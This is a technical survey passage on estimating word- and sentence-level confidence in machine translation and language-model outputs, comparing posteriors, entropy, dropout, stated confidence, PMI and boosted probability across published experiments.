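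*On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors* (Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney, 2010) showed that the same formula works for sentences of different lengths if a program first aligns every candidate with the chosen sentence and fills the gaps with empty words. The table uses the paper's example, with "a b c" as the chosen sentence, and assumes the four candidates are equally probable.

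| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Edits from "a b c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | a | – | b | c | – | 0 |
| a c b | a | c | b | – | – | 2 |
| a d c b | a | – | d | c | b | 2 |
| a d b | a | d | b | – | – | 2 |
| Posterior of the entry in "a b c" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | |

Subtracting each posterior from 1 and adding the results gives 1.5 expected errors, which equals the average of the four edit counts. The posteriors at positions 1, 3 and 4 are the Levenshtein-based confidence scores of a, b and c. These three positions account for only half of the expected errors. The other half comes from the two empty positions, where "a b c" may be missing a word, and no word's confidence score reflects that.

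The Levenshtein-based posterior is thus part of the risk under WER. Ueffing and Ney had derived the count-based posterior from the risk under PER in the same way, with an additional term for sentence length. They expected each score to do best with labels based on its own error measure.

The sentence with the fewest expected word errors is usually also the most probable sentence. If the most probable sentence has a posterior of at least one half, no other sentence can have fewer expected errors. Choosing a sentence d edits away adds d errors if the most probable sentence is right, and saves at most d errors if it is wrong. On recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, Schlüter and colleagues found that the sentence-based rule and two word-based rules chose the same transcript for 95.8% of utterances. The sentence-based rule had a word error rate of 3.3% on those utterances and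 16.6% on the rest, so disagreement between the rules indicated that a transcript was likely to contain more errors.

### Results on three translation tasks

Ueffing and Ney first tested the scores on printer manuals translated from French to English by a phrase-based system. They chose the thresholds on separate development data and used lists of 10,000 candidates. The table shows the confidence error rate, with AUROC in brackets.

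| Score | WER labels | PER labels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.2% | 34.2% |
| Fixed position, N-best list | 39.7% (0.662) | 33.3% (0.662) |
| Window, N-best list | 31.6% (0.707) | 28.3% (0.734) |
| Window, word graph | 31.1% (0.724) | 27.3% (0.754) |
| Levenshtein alignment | 31.3% (0.726) | 28.1% (0.748) |
| Word counts | 31.9% (0.716) | 27.0% (0.765) |
| IBM model 1 | 39.2% (0.670) | 31.5% (0.710) |
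| Phrase table | 30.6% (0.744) | 27.4% (0.737) |

Allowing words to move mattered far more than the method used to allow it. Replacing a fixed position with a window reduced error under WER by about eight points, while the window, alignment and count scores differed by less than one point. The 99% confidence interval for the baseline was ±2.3 points, so the order of the best few scores is uncertain. Word counts did best under PER, as the risk argument predicts. The argument does not predict that the phrase table would do better than the Levenshtein alignment under WER, but it covers only scores computed from the system's own candidates.

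The phrase table lost this advantage on less specialised text. The next table covers European Parliament speeches translated from Spanish and news articles translated from Chinese, both into English. The labels come from the nearest reference.

| Score | Speeches, WER | Speeches, PER | News, WER | News, PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.2% | 23.5% | 46.2% | 32.7% |
| Levenshtein alignment | 25.7% (0.754) | 21.6% (0.742) | 37.2% (0.674) | 30.5% (0.675) |
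| Word counts | 27.6% (0.714) | 21.2% (0.783) | 37.0% (0.660) | 28.4% (0.720) |
| IBM model 1 | 27.7% (0.687) | 21.5% (0.725) | 42.9% (0.580) | 31.9% (0.599) |
| Phrase table | 26.8% (0.675) | 21.2% (0.709) | 37.3% (0.667) | 27.1% (0.718) |

On the speeches, AUROC was highest for the Levenshtein alignment under WER and for word counts under PER, both by clear margins. Ueffing and Ney found that the phrase models fitted the speeches less well than the manuals, where the same terms and phrasings recur. Word counts and the phrase table had the same confidence error rate on the speeches under PER, but AUROC was 0.783 for word counts and 0.709 for the phrase table. Word counts would therefore probably have been better for someone who wanted to move the threshold to catch more errors or raise fewer false alarms. The results for Chinese news followed the prediction less closely, since the phrase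 table had the lowest error rate under PER.

Because the scores draw on partly different information, Ueffing and Ney also combined the three best scores for each setting, using a weighted sum of their logarithms. On the manuals, the error rate fell from 30.6% to 29.5% under WER and from 27.0% to 25.4% under PER. On Chinese news, it fell from about 37% to 35.5% under WER and from about 27% to 25.8% under PER. On the speeches, it did not improve under WER. Under PER, it fell from 21.2% to 20.1%, but AUROC also fell, from 0.783 to 0.769. They chose the weights to minimise the error rate at one threshold, which doesn't guarantee a better ranking of the words.

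### What works without a statistical system's N-best list

Some translation systems return several candidates without usable probabilities. In 2003, Ueffing and Ney tried two word scores for these systems, both based on the Levenshtein alignment. The relative frequency of a word is the share of candidates that contain it in the aligned position. The rank-based score gives more weight to candidates near the top of the list. In a list of four, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a word that appears in the aligned position in the first and third candidates has a relative frequency of 0.5 and a rank-based score of 0.6.

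These simple scores did better than posteriors from the same lists. For manuals translated from French to English by an earlier system, the baseline error rate was 32.3%. Posteriors left it unchanged, while relative frequency reduced it to 28.1% and rank to 27.3%. The probabilities themselves were probably the problem. The shifting positions of words, which Ueffing and Ney blamed, can't be the main reason, because relative frequency used the same alignments. In 2003 the researchers adjusted only the weight of the language model. In 2007 they scaled the probability of the whole sentence, and Levenshtein-based posteriors then worked well.

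The phrase table and IBM model 1 need only the source sentence and one translation, so Ueffing and Ney could also test them on manuals translated by Systran, a commercial system that did not use statistical models. The phrase table cut the confidence error rate from 43.7% to 17.3% for Spanish to English, from 32.8% to 22.7% for French, and from 37.4% to 24.3% for German, where IBM model 1 did slightly better at 23.6%. The phrase table's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.88, higher than on the statistical systems' output. These results may overstate how well the method finds bad translations. Systran lacked the manuals' terminology, and the phrase table came from similar manuals, so the method could flag a word just because it was an unusual choice in that field.

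Raybaud and colleagues also avoided candidate lists. Their best word score used mutual information, which is high for pairs of words that occur together more often than chance would predict. They computed it from 465,750 translated sentence pairs, and scored each French word by its average mutual information with the English words near the same position. With this score, they flagged 87.3% of the words that annotators had marked as wrong and accepted 81.9% of the correct ones. The confidence error rate was 17.1%, slightly worse than the rate of about 16.5% from accepting every word. Correct words were so common that they made up about half of the flagged words, which cancelled out the benefit of catching errors. The score's usefulness therefore depends on whether a missed error is worse for the reader than an unnecessary check.

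External translation data remained useful after neural systems began to replace statistical ones. *UAlacant machine translation quality estimation at WMT 2018* (2018) combined phrase tables with a neural network to label words. *Perturbation-based QE* (2023) needs only repeated access to the translation system, not phrase tables or labelled examples. It changes the source words one at a time and records which output words change. It marks an output word as a probable error if too many of these source changes affect it. This works even for language models that return only text.

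Researchers who can see inside a neural translation system can measure its confidence more directly. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) estimated translation quality from information the system already produces while translating, with no further training or outside data. Their scores correlated with human judgements of quality about as well as those of the best estimators trained on human ratings.

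## Reading confidence directly from a pretrained model

In 2020, Fomicheva and colleagues introduced a way to estimate the quality of neural translations from numbers the network computes while generating each token. Most other estimators at the time treated the translation system as a black box and were trained on thousands of human-rated translations. Researchers have since applied the same scores to large language models, which can also be prompted for a confidence estimate in words. Some scores require more access to the model than others.

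| Score | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Probability of each token in the output | None |
| Entropy | Probabilities of all possible tokens, or at least the top few | None |
| Mean and variance under dropout | The model's weights | 10 to 30 more passes |
| Intermediate-layer scores | Activations at each layer | One projection onto the vocabulary per layer |
| Attention entropy | Attention weights | Very little |
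| Stated confidence | Text only | From a few extra tokens to one prompt per word |

### Scores from the output probabilities

To score a whole sentence, Fomicheva and colleagues used its length-normalised log probability:

average log probability = (1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

Averaging a translation's log probabilities can hide large differences between words. Human raters gave two translations from Estonian scores of 62 and 1 out of 100, but their average log probabilities were almost the same, at −0.50 and −0.48. In the bad translation, common function words had very high probabilities and content words had low ones. The standard deviation of the log probabilities is higher for a translation like this, so the researchers tested it as a separate score.

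Anyone who runs an open model can get all the token probabilities needed to compute entropy, but commercial services return only the few highest, if any. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' outputs, can get token probabilities from OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini 2.0 and later, and some open models that other companies host.

*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) estimates entropy from a partial list of token probabilities by treating all the missing tokens as one. If a service returns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the remaining 0.1 goes to a single extra token, and the entropy is 1.57 bits. If ten tokens share that 0.1 equally, the true entropy is 1.90 bits, so the estimate is too low. *EAGer* (2025) instead rescales the top probabilities to sum to one and describes the result as a strong approximation to the full entropy.

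### Scores from inside the network

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same text through the network N times, with different units missing each time. If a token's surprisal in pass n is s_n, then:

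mean = (1/N) Σ s_n

variance = (1/N) Σ (s_n − mean)²

Suppose one token has a surprisal of 1 bit in each of four passes, and another has 0.2, 0.4, 1.4 and 2 bits. Both have a mean of 1 bit, but their variances are 0 and 0.54. The first token might be one of two equally good synonyms. The second token's probability depends on which units are missing, which suggests that the model has not learned this case well.

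Fomicheva and colleagues used 30 passes, although using more than 10 hardly improved results on their development data. Even 10 passes take a lot of computation for a large model, and some models have no dropout layers. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) describes dropout methods as often unsuitable or too computationally demanding for large language models.

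Intermediate-layer scores use the network's partial results. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes each token through a stack of layers, and a final matrix W converts the last layer's output into logits. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same matrix to the output h of an earlier layer l:

p_l = softmax(W h_l)

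This gives the probabilities the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer. A program can compute the surprisal of the final token at layer l, measure how far p_l is from the final distribution, or record the first layer at which the final token ranks highest. A token that first ranks highest at layer 39 of 40 was a close choice, unlike one that takes the lead at layer 10, which later layers only confirm.

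Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention. For each word it writes, a translation model gives every source token j a weight α_j, and the weights sum to 1. The entropy, −Σ α_j log α_j, is low when one source token gets most of the weight. A transformer computes many sets of weights, in parallel "heads" at every layer, so getting a single entropy score requires averaging them or choosing one.

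### The first results in neural translation

Fomicheva and colleagues built translation systems for six language pairs, with training data ranging from 564,000 examples for Nepali to 23.7 million for German. Professional translators rated translations of Wikipedia sentences from 0 to 100, with six ratings per test sentence. The table shows Pearson correlations between the scores and the average ratings for 1,000 sentences per pair. The signs are reversed for scores where lower should mean a better translation.

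| Score | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of log probabilities | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Mean under dropout | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
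| Variance under dropout | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Similarity of translations under dropout | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Attention entropy, averaged | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Best trained estimator | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Averaging over dropout passes improved on the ordinary log probability for every pair. For four of the six pairs, the best dropout score did about as well as or better than the best of the trained estimators, which learned from 7,000 rated translations per pair. All the methods did poorly on German, probably because the translations were so good. Half the ratings fell between about 81 and 93, which left little difference in quality to predict.

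Attention entropy was a weak indicator of translation quality, perhaps because a good translation of a word may depend on several source words. Choosing the best attention head and layer helped for most language pairs, but this requires human ratings, which the method was meant to avoid.

Dropout also made the scores more sensitive to unfamiliar text. Without dropout, the average log probability for Estonian was −0.440 on text like the training data and −0.445 on the 500 Wikipedia sentences least like that data. With dropout, the averages were −0.592 and −0.685, a statistically significant difference.

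A better translation system does not necessarily have more informative probabilities. On 400 Estonian sentences, switching from beam search to sampling lowered the average human rating from 59 to 42 but raised the correlation between log probability and rating from 0.48 to 0.53. Averaging the predictions of four separately trained models raised the rating to 61 and the correlation to 0.54. Over 60 passes through a system's training data, translation quality levelled off while the correlation declined. Once a model gets most training examples right, further training can still reduce its loss by making it more confident.

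### Finding wrong words in twelve translation directions

Those correlations apply to whole sentences. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested whether similar scores could find individual errors. They used three collections of translations, which together cover 12 directions:

- Wikipedia text that the model mBART-50 translated from English into six languages, with one set of corrections by professional translators.
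- Mixed texts that Aya23, a language model with 35 billion parameters, translated in six directions for WMT24, the 2024 edition of the annual translation workshop. Annotators marked the errors.
- Social media posts and biomedical abstracts that the model NLLB translated from English into Italian and Dutch. Six translators per language corrected them independently.

In the corrected texts, any token that a translator changed counts as wrong. The table shows average precision, which for random scores would equal the share of wrong tokens. XCOMET is a separate network trained on human quality ratings and error annotations.

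| Score | Wikipedia, mBART-50 | WMT24, Aya23 | Posts and abstracts, NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mean surprisal under dropout | 0.43 | – | 0.24 |
| Variance of surprisal under dropout | 0.47 | – | 0.26 |
| Surprisal at the best intermediate layer | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Attention entropy, averaged | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
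| XCOMET-XXL, labels | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| XCOMET-XXL, probabilities | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Human editors | – | – | 0.28 |

Variance under dropout was the best score that required no training, but entropy came close and takes only one pass. Aya23 has no dropout layers, so entropy was the best of these scores available for that model. Its average of 0.10 was raised largely by Czech–Ukrainian, where it scored 0.20 and random scored 0.05. For English–Japanese, it scored 0.03 and random scored 0.02. Using signals from inside the network did not help much, since surprisal at the best intermediate layer was about as good as ordinary surprisal, and attention entropy was near chance.

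Variance under dropout had been one of the weaker scores for whole sentences. The difference is probably because a token's probability has little room to vary when it is near 1, so a single token's variance also reflects how probable the token is. Fomicheva and colleagues computed the variance of the sentence average, in which changes in individual tokens' probabilities partly cancel out.

XCOMET normally labels each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. With these labels, it did no better than the best untrained scores. On Italian Wikipedia text, 51% to 60% of the tokens it flagged were actual errors, but it found only 26% to 32% of all errors. Adding up its probabilities for the three error labels gave a graded score that performed much better.

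Human editors often disagreed about what to change. NLLB translated "jump through extra hoops" literally into Italian, as making an extra jump. One editor used an Italian idiom about death-defying leaps, another wrote of extra and superfluous steps, and a third rewrote most of the sentence. When Sarti and colleagues used one editor's changes to predict another's, average precision was 0.28. Average precision understates how well people do, because an editor's changes are yes-or-no labels that can't rank tokens by severity. F1 was 0.41 for the editors, compared with 0.37 for XCOMET's probabilities and 0.34 for variance under dropout, each at its best threshold.

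The choice of editor also affected the results. Six editors changed between 6% and 22% of the tokens in the same Italian translations, and the average precision of surprisal ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 depending on whose changes counted as errors. When only one editor's changes counted, the confidence intervals of the better scores overlapped so much that their order could easily change. Sarti and colleagues therefore counted how many editors had changed each token and correlated the scores with those counts. The correlations rose as they added editors, most steeply for variance under dropout, which overtook XCOMET's default labels. Part of these scores' apparent weakness therefore comes from testing them against one editor's preferences.

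### Confidence stated in words

Asking a chat model about its own output requires no access to probabilities. Marashian and colleagues tested this approach with Aya23 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using the WMT24 error annotations for translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. They gave each model its own translation in a separate conversation, describing it only as the work of "an LLM".

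With one prompt, the model listed doubtful passages. With the other four, it rated confidence for each word or each token in turn, using either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The table gives averages over the five languages, first for Aya23 and then for Llama 3. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

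| Method | F1 | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 / 0.06 | – | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Probability | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| Entropy | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.31 / 0.33 | – |
| Number for each word | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.53 / 0.59 |
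| Number for each token | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Label for each token | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

For individual languages, F1 ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 and calibration error from 0.03 to 0.70. No method was best in every case. Asking the model to label each word gave the highest average F1 for Llama 3 but the lowest for Aya23, other than random guessing. Both models are from 2024, so newer ones may judge their own translations better.

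Stated confidence had almost no correlation with probability or entropy, with rank correlations from −0.14 to 0.19. For example, one Russian translation of "Plougheth mine feeldes" says the fields are being irrigated. When asked, the model was very certain about "my fields" and very uncertain about every token of the wrong verb, in exact agreement with the annotator. But its token probabilities were 0.09 for the first token of "my fields", which was correct, and 0.17, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89 for the four tokens of the verb. The last three were high because the rest of the verb was easy to predict once the model had begun it.

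Across the test data, in words where the probability threshold flagged at least one token, it flagged only 29% of the tokens for Aya23 and 40% for Llama 3. This is one reason to score a whole word by its least probable token, as some speech researchers do.

The two kinds of score might correlate weakly because they contain different information, in which case they could work well together, or because both are noisy measures of the same thing. Marashian and colleagues did not test a combination.

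Stated numbers are also coarse. Every number from either model was a multiple of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's word scores were multiples of 0.2, so many words tied. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) gets finer scores from the probabilities the model assigns to the digits. If the first digit after "0." is 9 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.1, the expected value of that digit is 8.3, which gives a confidence of 0.83. In a test with Qwen3-32B, 28.1% of the examples had to be rejected to reach 98% accuracy on the rest with this method, compared with 39.7% with the stated numbers alone. However, the method requires access to token probabilities, and the main advantage of asking a model for its confidence is that it doesn't.

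Asking about every word also takes many prompt tokens. For Czech translations by Aya23, the prompt asking for a list averaged 131 tokens per translation, while the prompts asking for a number for each word totalled about 6,800. For Hindi, asking about each token took more than 38,000.

### What low scores mean when few words are wrong

F1 depends heavily on how common errors are, so an F1 of 0.2 doesn't necessarily mean a detector has failed. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector that always catches 60% of wrong words and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones, tested on 1,000 words from three translation systems of different quality.

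| Wrong words | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 204 | 132 | 61% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 30 | 190 | 14% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 6 | 198 | 3% | 0.06 |

The detector distinguishes right words from wrong ones equally well in all three cases. But as translations improve, false alarms outnumber the remaining errors, and both F1 and average precision fall. About 5% of the tokens in the Aya23 translations were wrong, and 1% or 2% in Japanese. An average precision of 0.10 on the Aya23 translations is twice the chance level of about 0.05, while 0.46 on the Wikipedia translations is about a third above chance.

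Rare errors are only part of the explanation. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are and is 0.5 by chance, yet in the tests by Marashian and colleagues it ranged from only 0.51 to 0.68 for individual languages. Better thresholds would not have helped much. For Aya23, choosing them on the test data itself, which gives an upper limit, raised entropy's average F1 only from 0.13 to 0.15. The scores contain information about errors, but a translator who relied on them would mostly be checking correct words.

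Entropy's low calibration error of 0.05 or 0.06 is also weak evidence in its favor, since a constant score of 0.95 would have a lower error if 95% of tokens were correct.

### Tests on question answering

The same scores often work better on questions with short factual answers. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested 12 open models on questions about images. One of their methods, P(true), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. The method that takes the most compute compares the meanings of ten sampled answers. The table shows AUROC by answer length, and each method's compute as a multiple of answering once.

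| Score | Cost | Short | One sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(true) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Comparison of ten samples | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The temperature setting divides the logits before softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 1.2 bits at temperature 1, but less than 0.001 bits at 0.1. Many systems use a low temperature to make answers more predictable, but this removes most of the information from the entropy. Seifi and colleagues therefore generated a second answer at temperature 1 only to measure entropy. Measuring entropy this way nearly matched the ten-sample method on short answers but barely helped on long ones, where correctness depends less on any single token. P(true)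 improved with model size, and for long answers from models with 26 to 72 billion parameters it reached 0.76, against 0.72 for comparing samples.

The prompt also affects how well token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. Across five models and four sets of questions, AUROC averaged 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702, so the choice of prompt can change which kind of score looks better. Given only the question, a model may assign a higher probability to starting a full sentence, which would make a bare "Paris" improbable even when it is right. Sarti and colleagues and Marashian and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing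 the original translation prompts.

Stated confidence also has weaknesses. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to judge, the models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence on average than plausible wrong ones, and gave both the same confidence in 46% of pairs. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma model, when asked to verify its answers, confirmed 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. Gemma's stated confidence and log probability predicted correctness almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76.

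How a program combines token probabilities can matter more than which kind of score it uses. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares averages with scores based on the weakest part of an answer. Its method averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages each pair of neighbouring words and takes the lowest result. A single word at 0.2 between two words at 0.9 gives a score of 0.55, while two neighbouring words at 0.2 give a score of 0.2. One unusual name therefore lowers the score less than a doubtful phrase does.

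When Llama 2 answered SQuAD's questions about short passages, the average log probability had an AUROC of 0.39, compared with 0.75 for the least probable token and 0.84 for the weakest word pair. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the three measures were nearly equal, at 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75. Qiao and colleagues argue that averaging hides short errors in long answers. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.39, so answer length or something else about the data probably contributed to the low score.

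### Which score to try first

Entropy is a sensible first choice for finding wrong words if the program can get the probabilities of at least the top few tokens. It matched or beat surprisal on all three collections Sarti and colleagues tested, without extra computation. The program should compute it at temperature 1, after the same prompt that produced the output. If only the chosen tokens' probabilities are available, the lowest one in each word is a reasonable substitute.

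Dropout is worth trying on a small translation model that includes it, particularly for rating whole sentences, where the mean is better than the variance. For answers of a sentence or more from a large model, P(true) has the strongest evidence among the methods that need less computation. If a service returns only text, asking for a list of doubtful passages costs far less than asking about each word, and in translation it found errors about as well.

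The ranking of these methods changed with the model, language and output length, so labelling some outputs from the intended task is worthwhile before choosing a method. A sample of 1,000 words may contain only 50 errors, or 10 if it comes from a strong translation system, which is too few to distinguish methods whose AUROCs differ by a few hundredths.

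## Correcting for outputs that could be worded in several ways

A perfect translation can have a low probability because other good wordings get some of the probability too. For example, a model translating the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen" might have written "I will" so far, and give "begin" a probability of 0.48, "start" 0.47, and wrong words the remaining 0.05. If the model writes "begin", that token scores 0.48, although 0.95 of the probability is on valid words. The score would be the same if the other 0.52 were all on wrong words.

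These losses multiply over a sentence. A translation with five choices between two equally good words has a sequence probability of about 0.03 at most, even if the model is certain of everything else. Length normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because a sentence of the same length with only one good wording would still score higher.

### Why the probability spreads out

Dinh and Niehues give two reasons why a valid word can get a low probability when other words are also valid. First, softmax probabilities sum to one, so two valid words can't both score close to 1. Second, each training example has a single reference text, and training treats every other word as wrong. Suppose the training data include "Ich werde anfangen" twice, once translated as "I will begin" and once as "I will start". The loss for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability of the reference word. Probabilities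 of 0.99 for "begin" and 0.01 for "start" give a total loss of 4.6, while 0.5 for each gives 1.4, so training favours the even split. Scoring every word separately, without softmax, would not be enough, because each word would still be right in one example and wrong in the other, and the score with the lowest loss would still be 0.5.

In one real example, people rated "Brief note on the press – Friday" 0.98 out of 1 as a translation of a German headline. Tower, a language model specialised in translation, gave it a score of 0.02. Tower gave "Brief" a probability of 0.19, lower than "Short" (0.40) and "A" (0.34), either of which could also have begun a good translation.

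A comparison of two tasks supports this explanation. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, used Whisper both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English. Most of the tokens that Whisper chose for transcripts had probabilities close to 1, while the probabilities for translations were much more spread out. Human annotators who looked at the most probable tokens at each step usually found one valid token in transcription and more than one in translation. Because a transcript normally has one correct wording, corrections for alternative wordings are of little use in speech recognition.

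### Multiple-choice answers

The problem also affects multiple-choice questions when a program picks the option with the highest probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named it after the different strings, or surface forms, that can express the same idea. One of the paper's examples asks what a person who wants to get under water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A language model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little of the remaining probability, so the program can pick "puddle" instead.

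One correction uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:".

PMI(y) = log [p(y | question) / p(y | generic prompt)]

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0005 after the generic prompt, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.001 and 0.00001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but its probability is only 4 times what it was after the generic prompt, compared with 100 times for "whirlpool bath". PMI therefore ranks "whirlpool bath", the right answer, first.

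Holtzman and colleagues tested PMI on 16 sets of questions without giving the models any worked examples. At every model size, PMI was best or tied for best among the methods on more than 60% of the sets. The table shows the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on four of these sets.

| Questions | Probability | Average log probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
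| OpenbookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

PMI assumes that an answer's general probability is unrelated to whether it is right. This is false for HellaSwag, where many wrong endings are strange sentences even out of context, and apparently for ARC Easy, where right answers are often stock phrases. In both cases, dividing by the general probability removes useful information.

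To test whether competition between wordings explained the gains, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions. One asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. The usual method compares the probabilities of the two reasons. The reversed method compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each reason, so the model scores the same string both times and no wording competes with another. Changing the time to 3:30 lowered the log probability of that reason from about −16 to −20, but the reversed score stayed at about −12.

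The accuracy results are weaker evidence. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability for four of the eight models and lowered it for three, including the two largest. For those two, PMI on the original questions scored more than 5 points higher than plain probability on the reversed questions. The reversed questions' less natural wording may explain part of the gap, but PMI may also correct for something other than competition.

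*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) points out that PMI also creates a new kind of competition. An answer that fits many questions has a high general probability, so PMI lowers its score even when it is right. The paper also identifies when competition between wordings can't change the result. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for every other string. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In general, competition between wordings is harmless when the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

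Listing the options in the prompt puts most of the probability on them. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. PMI generally reduced the accuracy of the strongest of these models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend listing lettered options and using plain probability for such models. For base models, they recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and applying a correction such as PMI.

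### Adding up the dominant tokens

A prompt can't list every good translation of a sentence, so open-ended text needs another correction. The method that Dinh and Niehues proposed in 2025, boosted probability, gives a token credit for the valid alternatives at the same step. It assumes that the valid tokens are the dominant ones, whose probabilities stand out from the rest. A program sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest and looks for large drops. The drop after the token in position i counts if

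p(i) − p(i+1) > max(0.3 × p(i), 0.005)

The dominant tokens are those before the last such drop. Each dominant token's score is the sum of all the dominant tokens' probabilities, and any other token's score is its own probability. An output's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

In the "Ich werde anfangen" example, the drop from 0.48 for "begin" to 0.47 for "start" is too small to count. If no wrong word has a probability above 0.005, the drop after "start" is the last one that counts. "Begin" and "start" then both score 0.95, and a wrong word scores at most 0.005.

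The rule can also include improbable tokens. If the two highest probabilities are 0.90 and 0.04 and the rest are below 0.005, the last large drop comes after the second token, which then scores 0.94 instead of 0.04. Greedy decoding would never choose that token, but sampling might, and text from another source can contain many such tokens.

Dinh and Niehues tested boosted probability on 16 combinations of task, model and language. The Pearson correlation with output quality averaged 0.092 for raw probability, 0.221 for entropy and 0.286 for boosted probability. Most of the gain over raw probability came from the ten translation tests, where the averages were 0.15 for raw probability, 0.30 for entropy and 0.40 for boosted probability. On the six tests of summarisation and question answering, the averages were 0.00, 0.08 and 0.09. Boosted probability's lead over entropy depends heavily on one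 Chinese–English test, in which boosted probability had a correlation of 0.688 and entropy 0.082. Without that test, the lead falls from 0.065 to about 0.03.

The quality scores in these 16 tests came from automatic metrics. When Dinh and Niehues instead used human ratings of other systems' translations, the gains over raw probability were smaller. The average correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.17 in one language pair and from 0.18 to 0.24 in the other.

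The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random labels and 1 for perfect ones, measured how well each method found wrong words. With the models that had produced the translations, boosted probability averaged 0.19, compared with 0.16 for raw probability and 0.24 for a trained estimator. Entropy scored −0.11, worse than chance. This is hard to reconcile with Sarti and colleagues' finding that entropy was at least as good as surprisal, so both are worth testing on the intended data.

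The exact rule for finding dominant tokens seems to matter little. Treating a fixed number of top tokens as dominant, with the number chosen on development data, worked almost as well.

### Scoring each token independently

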